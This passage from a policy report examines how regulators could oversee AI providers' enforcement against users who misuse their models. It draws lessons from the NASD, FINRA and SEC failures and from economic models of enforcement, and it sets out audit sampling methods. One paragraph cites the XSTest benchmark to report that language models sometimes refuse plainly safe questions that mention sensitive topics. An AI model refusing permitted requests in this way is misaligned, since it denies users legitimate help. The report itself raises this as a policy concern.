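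The SEC did no better with the parts it was responsible for. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had carried out two investigations and three examinations without uncovering the fraud. Its Fort Worth examiners had suspected since 1997 that Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money, but the SEC did not open a serious investigation for years.

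### The Chicago Board Options Exchange

In June 2013 the SEC fined the Chicago Board Options Exchange (CBOE) $6 million, its first financial penalty against an exchange for failures of regulatory oversight. The case concerned rules on short selling, in which a trader sells shares he does not own and must deliver them by a deadline. In February 2009 the exchange received a complaint that a customer of one of its member firms might be breaking these rules. The staff assigned to investigate did not know how to tell whether a trader had failed to deliver, and they were unsure whether the rule covered that kind of customer. The exchange closed the investigation later that year.

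The exchange had transferred responsibility for these rules between departments in 2008. According to the SEC, the exchange's investigators never received formal training on the rules, and nobody checked that they had read them. The exchange still had a surveillance programme and a file with a no-action decision. To detect a similar lack of training, the examiners in the Halden example would have to ask an analyst to explain what bank fraud looks like, as well as read her notes.

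The exchange then hindered the SEC's own investigation of the firm. It failed to provide information SEC staff had requested and helped the firm write its defence. Exchange staff edited the draft, and some of their changes were inaccurate and misleading. The SEC also found that the exchange had paid some members to cover their trading losses, which no rule allowed. The exchange agreed to the fine and to reforms of its regulatory staff and procedures.

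Ignorance explains why the case was closed, but not the help with the defence. An AI provider's sales team could similarly help a large customer draft answers to the regulator's questions about misuse. Requiring providers to disclose any contact with a customer about an open public investigation would be a simple precaution.

### How an enforcer comes to serve those it polices

Dealers controlled the NASD directly through seats and votes. Before 1996 the by-laws guaranteed member firms a majority on the board. The SEC found that staff could not begin a disciplinary case without permission from district committees drawn from those firms, so charging a large dealer required the consent of its colleagues and competitors. The committees also judged the cases, approved the settlements and decided who could join the association.

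An AI provider's ordinary customers don't have seats on its board, so this problem would mainly affect an industry-wide body. A milder form can arise when an investor in a provider also sells access to its models, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic.

Money can influence an enforcer even when the people paying it have no votes. FINRA gets most of its funding from its members' fees, but no firm's fee depends on how a particular investigation ends, whereas an AI provider loses a customer's payments when it bans them. An enforcer that keeps the fines it collects has the opposite incentive, because it can profit from punishing people. FINRA keeps fine money separate from its operating budget and restricts its use (FINRA, 2026). An AI provider could have a similar conflict of interest if it kept banned customers' unused credit. A regulator could require a refund or hold the money until the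 appeal is over.

Commercial ties also influence how staff see their job. The NASD had adopted "customer service" as a goal throughout the organisation, including enforcement. Its managers asked member firms to rate individual examiners, which gave examiners a reason to be gentle with the firms they inspected. In 1992 an executive congratulated staff on a disciplinary case by calling it good service to "our market maker customers", though a case that pleases a powerful group can still be well founded. The users Anthropic and OpenAI police really are their customers, so the companies would have to separate their investigators from sales targets and customer satisfaction scores.

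Some capture happens because people expect to change jobs. A head of enforcement in the SEC's Fort Worth office helped to block investigations of Stanford. After he left, he repeatedly sought permission to represent Stanford and briefly did so. In 2012 he paid $50,000 to settle a government claim that he had broken conflict-of-interest rules. One case does not show how often the prospect of a job changes a decision. Staff also move between the private enforcer and the public regulator. Mary Schapiro became president of NASD Regulation in 1996, later led FINRA, and took over the SEC in January 2009. She became responsible for supervising FINRA just as its record on Stanford came into question. Such moves spread useful knowledge, but the regulator should not let people audit decisions they made in a previous job.

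Enforcers also defer to prominent people. Madoff chaired the Nasdaq board in the early 1990s, and he told SEC examiners he was on the shortlist to lead their agency. Any AI regulator should therefore look separately at how a provider treats its largest and best-known customers, who may receive fewer checks because people assume they are respectable.

All these problems last longer when nobody inspects the enforcer properly. The SEC conceded in 1996 that it "too has responsibility for overseeing the market". After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the GAO to review the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years. In its first report, in 2012, the GAO found that the SEC had concentrated on FINRA's examinations and enforcement. It had done little to review FINRA's executive pay or governance, even though it had put control of the board first in its 1996 settlement. The SEC explained that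 it had put its limited staff where investors had most at stake. The GAO was still recommending improvements in 2021.

### FINRA's request for an industry majority

On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry representatives outnumber public ones on its board, and the SEC published notice of the request on 10 November. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) compares the proposal with the present rules. The board currently has 12 public seats, 10 industry seats and one for the chief executive, according to a FINRA announcement.

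| | Present rules | Proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board size, including the chief executive | 16 to 25 | 13 to 20 |
| Majority among the other seats | Public | Industry, by one or two seats |
| Public share of those seats | About 55 percent in 2026 | 41.7 to 47.4 percent |
| Limit on consecutive service | 6 years | 9 years |
| Executive, finance, nominating and regulatory policy committees | No industry majority | Industry majority allowed |
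| Audit committee | Public majority and public chair | No change |

The smallest proposed board would have seven industry seats and five public seats, and the largest would have ten and nine. FINRA already reserves seven of the ten industry seats for firms of particular sizes, including three for small firms, according to its April *Election Notice* (2026).

The 1996 settlement requires that public representatives hold at least half of all seats, and the change would take them below that. FINRA is therefore applying separately to the SEC for relief from the requirement.

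FINRA mainly argues that circumstances have changed. The NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, so FINRA no longer polices a market it owns. Professional staff now decide which cases to bring, and members take no part in the independent process that decides those cases. The SEC would still supervise everything. FINRA also expects a smaller board with more industry members to be more efficient, involve a wider range of firms and have more expertise.

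The sale of Nasdaq removed one cause of the 1990s failure, because FINRA has no listings to lose to a rival exchange. The other cause was the dealers' influence over the NASD's rules, committees and priorities, which did not depend on who owned the market. FINRA's best answer is that its staff now control enforcement. But a board can still set the budget, appoint the chief executive and approve new rules even if it cannot choose individual cases. An industry majority on the nominating committee would also strongly influence who represents the public.

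Some critics already considered the public majority too weak. *FINRA Governance Review*, published by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, argued that the industry had "substantial control" over FINRA even when its board had 13 public governors and 10 from the industry. FINRA's by-laws say that public governors may have no "material business relationship" with a broker, so their independence depends largely on how FINRA interprets "material". The NASD's consultant had found the same weakness in the 1990s. PIABA's members earn their living by bringing claims against brokers, so they have their own interest in a stricter FINRA.

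It is hard to say how much the public majority matters in practice. In June 2026 the board, which still had that majority, approved proposals to make remote inspections of brokers' offices permanent and to lengthen the inspection cycle for some workplaces. Its chairman, Scott Curtis, who comes from the brokerage firm Raymond James, said the changes were "reducing unnecessary regulatory burdens and costs", FINRA (2026) reported. Public governors may have agreed because the changes were sensible or because they depend on industry colleagues to explain the business, and board votes alone would not show which.

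As of 23 November 2026, the proposal was still before the SEC. The agency's usual 240-day limit would give it until the summer of 2027 to decide. It can approve the change without Congress because the public majority comes from a settlement and FINRA's own rules. Legislators who want an AI enforcement body to keep its safeguards for decades would have to write them into the statute.

### The opposite complaint

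Many brokers complain that FINRA punishes too much and answers to nobody. It can end a person's career, but it is a private organisation. Voters cannot remove its leaders, and Congress does not control its budget. It also has power over people who never registered with it. Eric Smith, who founded a brokerage business in 1998, argued that FINRA had no authority over him because he had not registered. On 16 June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against him, but the judges questioned whether the SEC and FINRA can decide such cases without a jury, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

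FINRA's board was briefed in early June 2026 on the outside review of its enforcement, which was published later that month. FINRA appears open to the review's recommendations. Specialists interviewed for Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* expected firms to benefit from a more transparent process, more chances to defend themselves before FINRA brings charges, and an easier path to credit for cooperating.

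All three would help firms under investigation and could make enforcement more accurate, because a firm that sees the evidence early can correct a mistake. Credit for cooperation is riskier because, although it encourages firms to report their own failures, a generous enforcer could use it to reduce the penalty for any large firm with good lawyers. A regulator could check for this by comparing the discounts that large and small firms receive for similar conduct.

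The complaints that FINRA is too harsh and that it is captured can both be true. In the 1990s its predecessor, the NASD, was harsh towards the small SOES firms but lenient towards the large dealers.

These failures support Steele's case for giving SROs only a narrow role in AI. His case is strongest for rule-making, where an industry can do the most damage by writing lenient standards for itself. It is harder to apply to detection, because under any system someone at the provider has to look at the traffic.

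The SEC still supported self-regulation in 1996. It valued the industry's expertise, speed and stricter ethical standards, and tried to keep them by taking enforcement decisions away from the members. Defenders of the model can add that direct public regulation also failed with Madoff and Stanford, since the SEC missed both frauds for years despite having fuller legal powers than FINRA.

That comparison counts against the claim that a public agency would obviously have done better than private enforcers. It is less reassuring about delegated enforcement as a whole, which depends on the public agency being competent enough to catch the private enforcers' failures.

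## Why a delegate enforces too little or too much

Votes, pay and favours explain some of the failures at the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange. A private enforcer without those problems can still do too little, because it pays for every investigation while other people get much of the benefit. If a regulator then fines it only for missed cases, it may start to ban innocent customers. Economists have modelled under-enforcement mainly for financial SROs and over-enforcement mainly for internet companies.

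### Why an SRO goes easy on its members

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) whose members compete for customers. Suppose a customer gives a broker money to invest. The investment returns either $200 or $20, and only the broker sees which. If it returns $200, a dishonest broker can report $20 and keep the other $180. The customer can promise the broker a bonus for reporting a high return, or rely on the SRO to investigate low reports and punish brokers who lied. Punishment costs the customer less, but it works only if the SRO investigates often enough.

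The self-regulatory organization (SRO) first sets the chance of an investigation and the penalties to make its members as well off as possible. The brokers then compete by offering contracts to customers. If investigations are rare, a customer has to pay any broker a large bonus to keep him honest, and competition between brokers cannot remove that bonus. The SRO therefore investigates less often than customers would choose. The brokers in the basic model don't cheat, but their customers overpay them.

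An earlier version, *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2000), showed that this lets risk-neutral brokers earn as much as a monopoly would. It also found that the SRO might investigate less if investigations became cheaper. The main restraint on the SRO is that customers with good alternatives will leave.

A government changes the result by acting after the SRO. It sees how often the SRO investigates and can add its own investigations, which cost more because it has less information. Customers pay for these, so some leave and the SRO's members lose business. The SRO can prevent this by investigating exactly as often as the government would if it acted alone, which leaves the government no reason to step in.

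*Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) gives a numerical example of this. In its main version, a self-regulatory organization (SRO) with no government above it investigates 32 percent of low reports and earns 17 points. If it keeps that rate under a government, the government adds its own investigations and the SRO's payoff falls to 10. If it investigates 67 percent, the government opens no cases and the SRO earns 11. It therefore chooses 67 percent, about twice the rate it chooses without oversight.

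The difference between 11 and 10 points is small, so the threat has to be credible. On these payoffs, an SRO that saw more than a one-in-seven chance of the government doing nothing would do better to stay at 32 percent. A regulator that quietly stops its audits could lose most of the benefit. Outsiders would find this hard to notice, because a regulator whose threat works may also never bring a case.

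Van Koten and Ortmann also tested the model on 168 participants in a Prague laboratory, half playing the SRO and half the government. In the last few of ten rounds, 50 to 60 percent of pairs made the predicted choices, compared with 11 percent for random play. Participants playing the government nearly always responded correctly, while those playing the SRO made more mistakes because they had to anticipate the response. The experiment supports the logic of the threat, but participants could see a table of everyone's payoffs, whereas a real enforcer has to guess what the regulator will do.

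### How well the model fits AI

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI well. Investigations cost money, and the delegate can investigate more cheaply than the government because it already has the information. But an AI provider is a company with shareholders, while the SRO in the model is an association that looks after its members.

*Demutualization and Enforcement Incentives at Self-regulatory Financial Exchanges* (Reiffen and Robe, 2008) extends the model to for-profit exchanges. It finds that in many circumstances these exchanges would enforce more strictly than exchanges owned by their traders, although regulators had worried that they would cut enforcement to save money. A shareholder-owned exchange cares less about its traders' income than a member-owned one does, so it relies less on large bonuses and more on punishment. An AI provider likewise has little reason to protect its customers'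 profits for their own sake.

However, this result depends on investors taking their trades elsewhere if they fear dishonest traders. The people Halden defrauded were not the provider's customers, so they could not respond by leaving. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, call such victims "involuntary bystanders" and argue that the case for holding platforms liable is strongest when they suffer the harm. When AI users harm outsiders, the provider faces little of the pressure that restrains a lax SRO. It faces more when the victims are customers, such as the firms whose API keys criminals stole.

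The government in the model also knows how often the SRO investigates and can investigate cases itself. An AI regulator would have to infer the provider's effort from the provider's records, and it could investigate few cases alone without the provider's logs. The regulator's main threat would be a fine or an order to improve.

Finally, investigations in the model are always accurate, so no honest broker pays a penalty. Providers' analysts sometimes penalize innocent users and clear guilty ones, and a realistic account has to include both errors.

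### A worked example with one provider

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 customers a year use a provider's model for fraud. The provider gains $20,000 from each one it sanctions, mainly by avoiding bad publicity. The easiest fraudster costs $1,000 to catch, the next $2,000, and so on up to $100,000 for the hardest. The provider catches 20 and stops, because catching the 21st would cost $21,000, more than it would gain.

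Each fraudster also takes $60,000 from people outside the company. If the provider counted those losses as its own, it would catch the 80 fraudsters who each cost less than $80,000 to catch.

In symbols, the provider sanctions a share *d* of all misuse. It gains *b* per unit of *d* and pays *cd*²/2, and unsanctioned misuse costs outsiders *H* per unit. Its own best choice is where the extra gain *b* equals the extra cost *cd*:

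provider's choice: *d* = *b*/*c*

best choice for society: *d* = (*b* + *H*)/*c*

With *b* = 2, *c* = 10 and *H* = 6, in millions of dollars, the shares are 0.2 and 0.8. The provider enforces too little whenever misuse harms outsiders and nobody makes it pay for that harm, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact figures.

Now suppose a regulator finds each missed case with probability *q* and imposes a fine, *F* in the formula's units. Missing a case costs the provider *qF* on average, so it chooses

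*d* = (*b* + *qF*)/*c*.

This equals society's choice when *qF* = *H*. If the regulator finds 5 percent of missed cases, *F* has to be 120, or $1.2 million for each case it finds. That is 20 times the harm, because the regulator finds only one missed case in 20.

| Share of missed cases the regulator finds | Fine per case that gives the right result | Fraudsters caught if the fine is $1.2 million |
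| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $600,000 | 100 |
| 5% | $1.2 million | 80 |
| 2% | $3 million | 44 |
| 1% | $6 million | 32 |
| 0% | No fine works | 20 |

If a regulator underestimates its own success rate, it sets the fine too high, and the provider spends up to $100,000 to stop a fraud worth $80,000 to prevent. If it overestimates the rate, the provider enforces much less than the regulator expects.

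A court may also refuse to approve a $1.2 million fine over a $60,000 fraud. The regulator could instead fine the provider for running a poor process, such as one with the two-minute target in the Halden case. Catching 80 fraudsters instead of 20 would lower the provider's profit by $1.8 million a year. If annual examinations reliably detected a poor process, a single fine slightly above that amount would be enough, and a provider that met the standard would pay no fine. With fines for each missed case, even a provider that caught the right 80 would be fined for about one missed fraudster a year.

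This is close to the choice lawyers make between strict liability, where a company pays for any harm, and negligence, where it pays only if it took too little care. Spier and Van Loo point out that under negligence a court must decide what reasonable care would have been, which is hard when the technology changes quickly. An AI regulator would face the same problem in deciding what a good fraud team looks like, although it could compare several providers.

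The formula may also overstate how much behaviour responds to penalties. Spier and Van Loo review research on liability for dangerous products, including one study of many industries and smaller studies of aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines. None found a clear link between liability and safety. This evidence is only suggestive, because other causes of accidents were changing at the same time and a regulator that inspects a company every year may influence it more than an occasional lawsuit would.

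### Fines that push towards wrongful bans

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalise people who could prevent a wrong but neither commit it nor chiefly profit from it. Accountants and lawyers can be in this position when their clients commit fraud. He treated punishing the wrongdoer as the normal approach. Gatekeeper liability is useful where that fails, for example because the wrongdoer is anonymous, abroad or too poor to pay. Halden's owner could be all three, but his provider has a known address and plenty of money.

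A gatekeeper stops misconduct by refusing to cooperate, and if it refuses the wrong person, that person bears most of the loss. For this reason, Hamdani (2002) argued in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* that making internet companies pay for all the harm their users do would cause them to block too much. His example was Yale University. In April 2000 the band Metallica sued Yale because students were using its network to share music on Napster, and Yale immediately blocked Napster. This removed a legal risk for Yale, but it also prevented any lawful use of Napster by students.

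In *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (2023), Grimmelmann and the economist Pengfei Zhang model a platform that knows only the probability that a user's post is harmful. The platform can take the post down, leave it up, or pay to find out for certain.

An AI provider has the same three options for a flagged account. Suppose an alert has a 1 percent chance of being right, an analyst can find out for $400 whether it is right, and an innocent customer would pay the provider $300 in future fees. A wrongful ban also costs that customer $2,000 in lost work. As in the fraud example, a missed fraudster costs the provider $20,000, plus $60,000 in expected fines if the regulator fines missed cases. The table gives the provider's average cost for each option.

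| Rules | Leave the account | Ban at once | Check first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fines | **$200** | $297 | $400 |
| Fines for missed cases only | $800 | **$297** | $400 |
| Fines for both errors | $800 | $2,277 | **$400** |

Without fines, the provider ignores the alert. If it is fined only for missed cases, it bans 99 innocent customers to stop one fraudster. When a ban is wrongful, the provider loses *m* and the customer loses *L*. The provider considers only *m*, so the regulator has to add an expected penalty of *L* for each wrongful ban. The provider then checks before banning, which also minimizes the total loss to everyone.

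The penalty for wrongful bans need not be exact. In this example, an average of about $104 per wrongful ban is enough to make checking cheaper than banning. The regulator may find wrongful bans more easily than missed cases, because banned users know they were banned and can complain. But few of them appeal, so a regulator that relied on complaints would probably miss many wrongful bans.

Banks facing a similar imbalance report too many innocent customers, and AI models can overreact more mildly by refusing harmless requests. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that unclear liability rules could make models too cautious. They cite XSTest, a 2024 benchmark on which language models sometimes refused plainly safe questions because the questions mentioned a sensitive topic. A provider's ban totals would not include such refusals.

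Hamdani proposed three remedies. The first is lower penalties, which can work when an intermediary loses money on everything it blocks, as an auction site does because it takes a share of each sale. An AI provider loses much less by blocking one request from a subscriber who pays a flat fee, although API customers pay by use. The second remedy is to regulate the contract between the company and its users, for example by requiring a refund and a proper review after a ban. The third is for the state to set the required level of monitoring, through regulation or a negligence rule. Delegated enforcement with an audit mostly follows the third approach, but it can also include contract rules.

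### What a provider gains from policing its users

The size of *b* matters because a provider that already has good reasons to police its users needs less pressure from a regulator. Nobody outside the company can measure *b* directly, but there is some evidence about what raises or lowers it.

**Reputation** affects companies when a case becomes public. OpenAI faced no reputational pressure over the Tumbler Ridge account until the public learned of the ban, after the shooting. Customers can also push a company towards leniency or openness, as when Anthropic stopped hiding its restriction on AI research a day after releasing Fable 5.

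Social media has a longer record. Spier and Van Loo cite a report that X, formerly Twitter, risked losing up to $75 million in revenue as advertisers left after its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Yet US consumers reported losing more than $1.2 billion in 2022 to frauds that began on social media, more than for any other contact method. Advertisers will apparently leave over a conspicuous scandal, but that has not kept ordinary fraud off these platforms.

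A visible enforcement programme can also weaken outside pressure. In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), customers can discipline an agent through his reputation, and a self-regulatory organisation can investigate him. These investigations can displace the reputational penalties and leave customers worse off. By analogy, journalists and legislators may pay less attention to a provider that publishes high ban totals.

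**Lawsuits** have had limited influence on US internet companies, because a 1996 law known as Section 230 generally protects them from liability for what their users post. AI providers are less certain of this protection because their models write the replies. British Columbia's suit against OpenAI may help clarify their liability. Even if the province wins, Halden's provider would face little risk of being sued by the victims, because each lost a modest sum and none could easily discover which company's model had written the message.

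**Revenue** reduces *b*. Anthropic's stock-market filing warned investors that enforcement might slow growth, because some of its revenue comes from customers who break its rules. This is good evidence that policing users costs the company money, and that it bans paying customers anyway.

The effect should be greatest for large customers. In the worked example, suppose one of the fraudsters also runs a legitimate business that pays the provider $500,000 a year. Banning that customer would leave the provider $480,000 worse off, so an expected fine of $60,000 would not change its decision. With a 5 percent chance of discovery, the fine would have to be $9.6 million to offset that loss. Blocking only the fraudulent use would keep most of the revenue and be fairer to the rest of the business. Readers cannot tell from Anthropic's published ban totals whether it treats large customers more gently.

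**Competition** can strengthen or weaken enforcement. In Reiffen and Robe's model, an exchange loses more by being lax when investors have better alternatives. *Competition among Exchanges and Enforcement Policy* (2013), an International Monetary Fund working paper, models two profit-seeking exchanges that compete for trading. When investors cannot judge how well each exchange monitors its brokers, competition produces a race to the bottom.

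AI customers similarly know little about how competing providers enforce their rules, but they notice when a provider bans them or refuses their requests. Competition should therefore raise *m*, the cost of a wrongful ban, more than it raises *b*. It may protect innocent users but do little for fraud victims, who don't choose between providers.

**Fear of regulation** makes a delegate enforce more in the DeMarzo model, and some historical evidence supports this. The NASD brought far more cases against large dealers once the SEC had opened its inquiry, though an actual investigation is a stronger pressure than the possibility of one. For AI the evidence is mixed, because OpenAI announced its looser reporting criteria under government pressure but said they were already in force.

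### When the regulator sees only the provider's records

The formula treats *q*, the chance that the regulator finds a missed case, as fixed, but in practice the provider partly controls it. Suppose the provider that catches 20 fraudsters misses the other 80 because its analysts wrongly close alerts on 30 and its filter never flags 50. The regulator re-examines one in ten closed alerts. On average it finds three of the 30 and none of the 50, so *q* is under 4 percent overall and zero for most of the missed cases.

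At $1.2 million a case, the provider's expected fine is $3.6 million. It could reduce this by training its analysts, as the regulator wants, or by making the filter less sensitive so that the 30 alerts never appear. The second option costs almost nothing and eliminates the expected fine, but the same fraudsters carry on. A provider that looked harder for misuse would generate more alerts, make more mistakes and pay more fines.

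*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) describes a proposal to make it harder for gatekeepers to benefit from this "head-in-the-sand" approach by requiring them to act on weaker suspicions and pass information to a designated regulator. This could stop an analyst from ignoring an alert, but a provider with no alert would have nothing to pass on.

Spier and Van Loo would judge a platform by what it was technically and financially able to prevent, because judging it by the precautions it took can reward a company for taking none. Under this standard, an AI regulator would ask whether a competent filter could have flagged Halden at a reasonable cost. The regulator can ask this only about frauds it learns of from someone other than the provider, such as a victim or a bank.

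## How a regulator can audit enforcement records

A regulator can fine a provider only for failures the regulator finds, and it will look for most of them in the provider's own files. The CFTC's reviewers could read every relevant file at the CBOE exchange, but an AI provider has far too many to read in full. Examiners would have to work from samples, and their conclusions would depend on the size and source of those samples.

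### What the record must contain

A good record lets an outsider decide a case again without the provider's help. The table uses the Halden case to show what that requires.

| Entry | In the Halden case | What examiners can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | The filter's score on 9 March, its version and its threshold | Whether the provider made the filter less sensitive |
| Evidence | The messages, the payment card and the linked accounts | Whether the evidence supports the decision |
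| Reviewer | The analyst's staff number, or a note that software decided | Whether a person looked at the case |
| Rule applied | The fraud clause of the usage policy, as worded that day | Whether similar cases fall under the same clause |
| Decision and reasons | "Closed: bank customer-service templates" | Whether the reasons fit the evidence |
| Time taken | Under two minutes | Whether analysts have time to read |
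| Sanction | A ban on three accounts, 30 March | Whether similar conduct brings similar sanctions |
| Appeal | The owner's story, the request for a contract, the second reviewer | Whether someone new looked at the case |
| Report to authorities | Any report to the police, or the reason for not making one | Whether the provider followed its own threshold |

Closed alerts need the same entries, apart from the sanction and usually the appeal. The written reason is especially useful, because an analyst who had to explain the decision of 9 March might have noticed that banks don't normally ask customers to move their savings to a new account. If software closes an alert, the provider should keep what examiners need to rerun the same filter on the same message. The file should also show how much the customer pays and whether the sales team contacted the investigators.

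The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires platforms to give users a shorter version of this record, called a "statement of reasons", for each restriction. According to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), the statement must describe the content and the measure taken, disclose any use of automated systems, and specify whether the content was illegal or only broke the platform's terms. That may be enough for a user who wants to know what happened, but an examiner would also need the conversation itself.

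It is harder to decide how long providers should keep these records. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes a DSA article that requires the largest platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years. For AI enforcement, a reasonable compromise would be to keep decisions and reasons for several years, but to delete the conversations behind closed alerts once the regulator has finished using them in its annual audit.

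### Re-reviewing bans

To find wrongful bans, examiners can draw files at random and decide each case again. They should mix bans with closed alerts and hide the provider's decision, because a reviewer who knows the provider banned someone will tend to see reasons for it. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, recommend a similar procedure for social media audits, in which two people classify each item separately, the auditor measures how often they agree, and a supervisory team settles disagreements.

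If a share *p* of all bans is wrongful, the chance that *n* random files contain no wrongful ban is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 300 files and a share of 1 percent, that chance is about 5 percent. Examiners who find no wrongful bans in 300 files can therefore be 95 percent confident that the share is below about 1 percent. This upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

| Files reviewed, no errors found | Highest plausible share of wrongful bans | Wrongful bans this allows among 11.4 million |
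| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 11.3% | 1.3 million |
| 300 | 1.0% | 114,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 11,400 |

The last column uses Anthropic's total for the first half of 2026. If a sample of 300 files contained no wrongful bans, there could still be as many as 114,000 in total. But that is a much narrower range than the appeal figures give, which is anything from 42,000 to about 1.2 million. Reviewing 300 files at half an hour each would take only 150 hours, and the number of files needed hardly depends on how many accounts the provider bans.

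Auditors do use samples of 25, as in the first row. In the first DSA audits, published in 2024, the accounting firm EY typically tested 25 items from any population above 250, and at least 15 more if it found an exception. Finding one error in 40 files gives almost the same upper limit on the error rate as finding none in 25, about 11 percent. EY was mainly checking whether a procedure worked, and a small sample may be adequate for that. An AI regulator that used samples of 25 to measure wrongful bans would learn very little.

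A single random sample also gives little information about rare kinds of case. If 1 percent of bans are for fraud, a sample of 300 files will include about three of them, and the rest may be mostly routine closures of fake accounts. Examiners should draw a separate sample for each reason for a ban, a method called stratified sampling.

Even a large sample can't reveal that a provider left something out of a file. If Halden's owner had sent the bank contract and the provider had lost it, the examiners would uphold the ban. They can partly protect against this by asking some of the banned customers for their side.

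### Re-reviewing no-action decisions

The same method works on closed alerts. In the earlier example of a provider with one million accounts, the filter flagged 5,895 accounts and reviewers closed about 4,835 of the flags. Ninety of the closed flags, or 1.9 percent, were real misuse. A random sample of 300 closed flags would contain five or six of these mistakes on average, and the chance of finding none is well under 1 percent. If an analyst had misread fraud messages as bank templates more than once, examiners would probably notice.

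Some checks don't need a sample. Examiners can plot how long every alert in the year took, and a cluster just under two minutes would suggest a target like the one in the Halden case. They can also search for identical wording. If the same sentence is given as the reason for 40,000 closures, analysts are probably pasting it in.

Hindsight can distort this test, because a reviewer who knows what the provider learned on 30 March will tend to think the mistake of 9 March was obvious. The second reviewer should therefore see only what the first could have seen on 9 March, and examiners should criticise a decision only if a competent analyst with the same information would have decided differently.

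The test cannot reach the other 100 misusers in the example, whom the filter never flagged.

### Comparing large and small customers

The NASD's total number of cases did not show how leniently it treated large dealers. To check whether a provider also favours large customers, examiners should compare large and small customers at each stage: alerts per million requests, the share of those alerts that analysts closed, the time taken to reach a decision, and the sanction imposed. Comparing only sanctions would miss cases where an analyst favoured a large customer by closing the alert.

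Large customers are few, so examiners should read all of their cases. Even then, the numbers may be too small to prove much. Suppose the provider bans 90 percent of small customers whose fraud it has confirmed. If it banned large customers at the same rate, chance alone would produce six or fewer bans in ten confirmed cases about once in 80 times. It would produce three or fewer bans in five cases about once in 12 times, so a result that low would give the examiners little more than a suspicion.

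A difference in sanctions may also have a good explanation. A one-person fraud firm should lose its account, but a tutoring app with 200,000 learners should not lose one because forty of them misused it. The fairest test is to remove the customer's name and spending from the file, ask an examiner what sanction the conduct deserves, and compare the answer with what the provider did. This works less well for customers whose contracts require the provider to delete prompts almost immediately. Those are often large businesses, so the regulator may have the least evidence about the customers a provider is most likely to favour.

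### Looking for misuse that nobody flagged

To estimate how many cases a provider missed, a regulator needs evidence beyond the enforcement records. It can read a random sample of ordinary traffic, plant test accounts, or collect reports from people outside the company.

Some social media companies already randomly sample their own content. According to *Doing Audits Right?*, Snapchat checks a random sample every day to estimate the share that breaks its rules, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. YouTube has people review random videos to estimate what its automated systems missed. Estimating within 5 points takes at most about 385 items, which is enough if rule-breaking is common.

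Serious misuse of AI is much rarer. If it occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 385 has about a 0.4 percent chance of including any. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, the regulator needs about 300,000 conversations. At two minutes each, reading them would take 10,000 hours, or about six people working for a year. The regulator could hardly estimate the rate from one case. Estimating it to within 20 percent would take about 96 cases, and therefore nearly 10 million conversations.

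The regulator can find missed misuse more efficiently by using the filter's scores. Suppose a provider handles 10 million interactions a day and misses 100 cases of misuse, half of them among the 100,000 interactions that scored just below the filter's threshold. One in 2,000 interactions in that group is misuse, so a random sample of about 6,000 gives a 95 percent chance of finding a case. The other 50 cases are scattered among the 9.9 million interactions that scored lower, where the same chance requires a sample of about 600,000. Those cases may be more important, because they involve methods that the filter does not detect at all.

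**Planted accounts** avoid the problem that misuse is rare, because the regulator creates the misuse itself. Its staff could set up fifty small companies that behave like Halden, with every message going to an address the regulator controls, and see how many the provider catches. If the provider catches 40, its detection rate for this kind of fraud is probably between 66 and 90 percent. If it also sanctioned 400 real frauds of the same kind, about 45 to 200 more probably got through.

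In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for social media, in which auditors observe how platforms treat simulated users. They cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as its explanation for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations alone would have had no reason to doubt them.

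Planted accounts test enforcement only against frauds that the testers thought of, and real criminals may be more inventive. The provider may also learn to recognise the planted accounts, for example if every test company is two weeks old and pays with a card from the same bank. The testers would be breaking the usage policy on purpose, so the law would have to protect them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends such protection for good-faith auditors if they follow established practice.

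**Outside reports** come from banks, victims, the police and other companies. A bank can give the regulator the text of a fraudulent message, and the regulator can ask each provider to search its logs for that text. Halden would come to light this way if no alert had gone off. The search fails if the provider has deleted the logs or the fraudster has rewritten the text.

With enough reports, the regulator can also estimate the total number of fraud accounts. Suppose the provider sanctioned 400 fraud accounts last year. Banks and police independently traced 50 fraud accounts to the same provider, and 20 of them were among the 400. If those 50 are a fair sample, the provider caught about 40 percent of all its fraud accounts, so there were about 1,000 and it missed about 600. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish and checking what share of the next catch is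 marked.

But the outside list is rarely a fair sample. A fraudster whom the provider banned on the first day has few victims to report him, so the list contains too large a share of missed cases and the estimate of 600 is too high. Clumsy frauds could make the estimate too low, because both the provider and the banks notice them. Comparing methods is still useful. If the estimated detection rate is 80 percent using planted accounts and 40 percent using outside reports, the test frauds are probably easier to catch than the real ones.

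### What the EU's platform audits found

The DSA is the closest existing model for these audits. Services with more than about 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo an independent audit every year. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor also makes recommendations and sets a deadline, and the platform must correct the problem and document how it did so.

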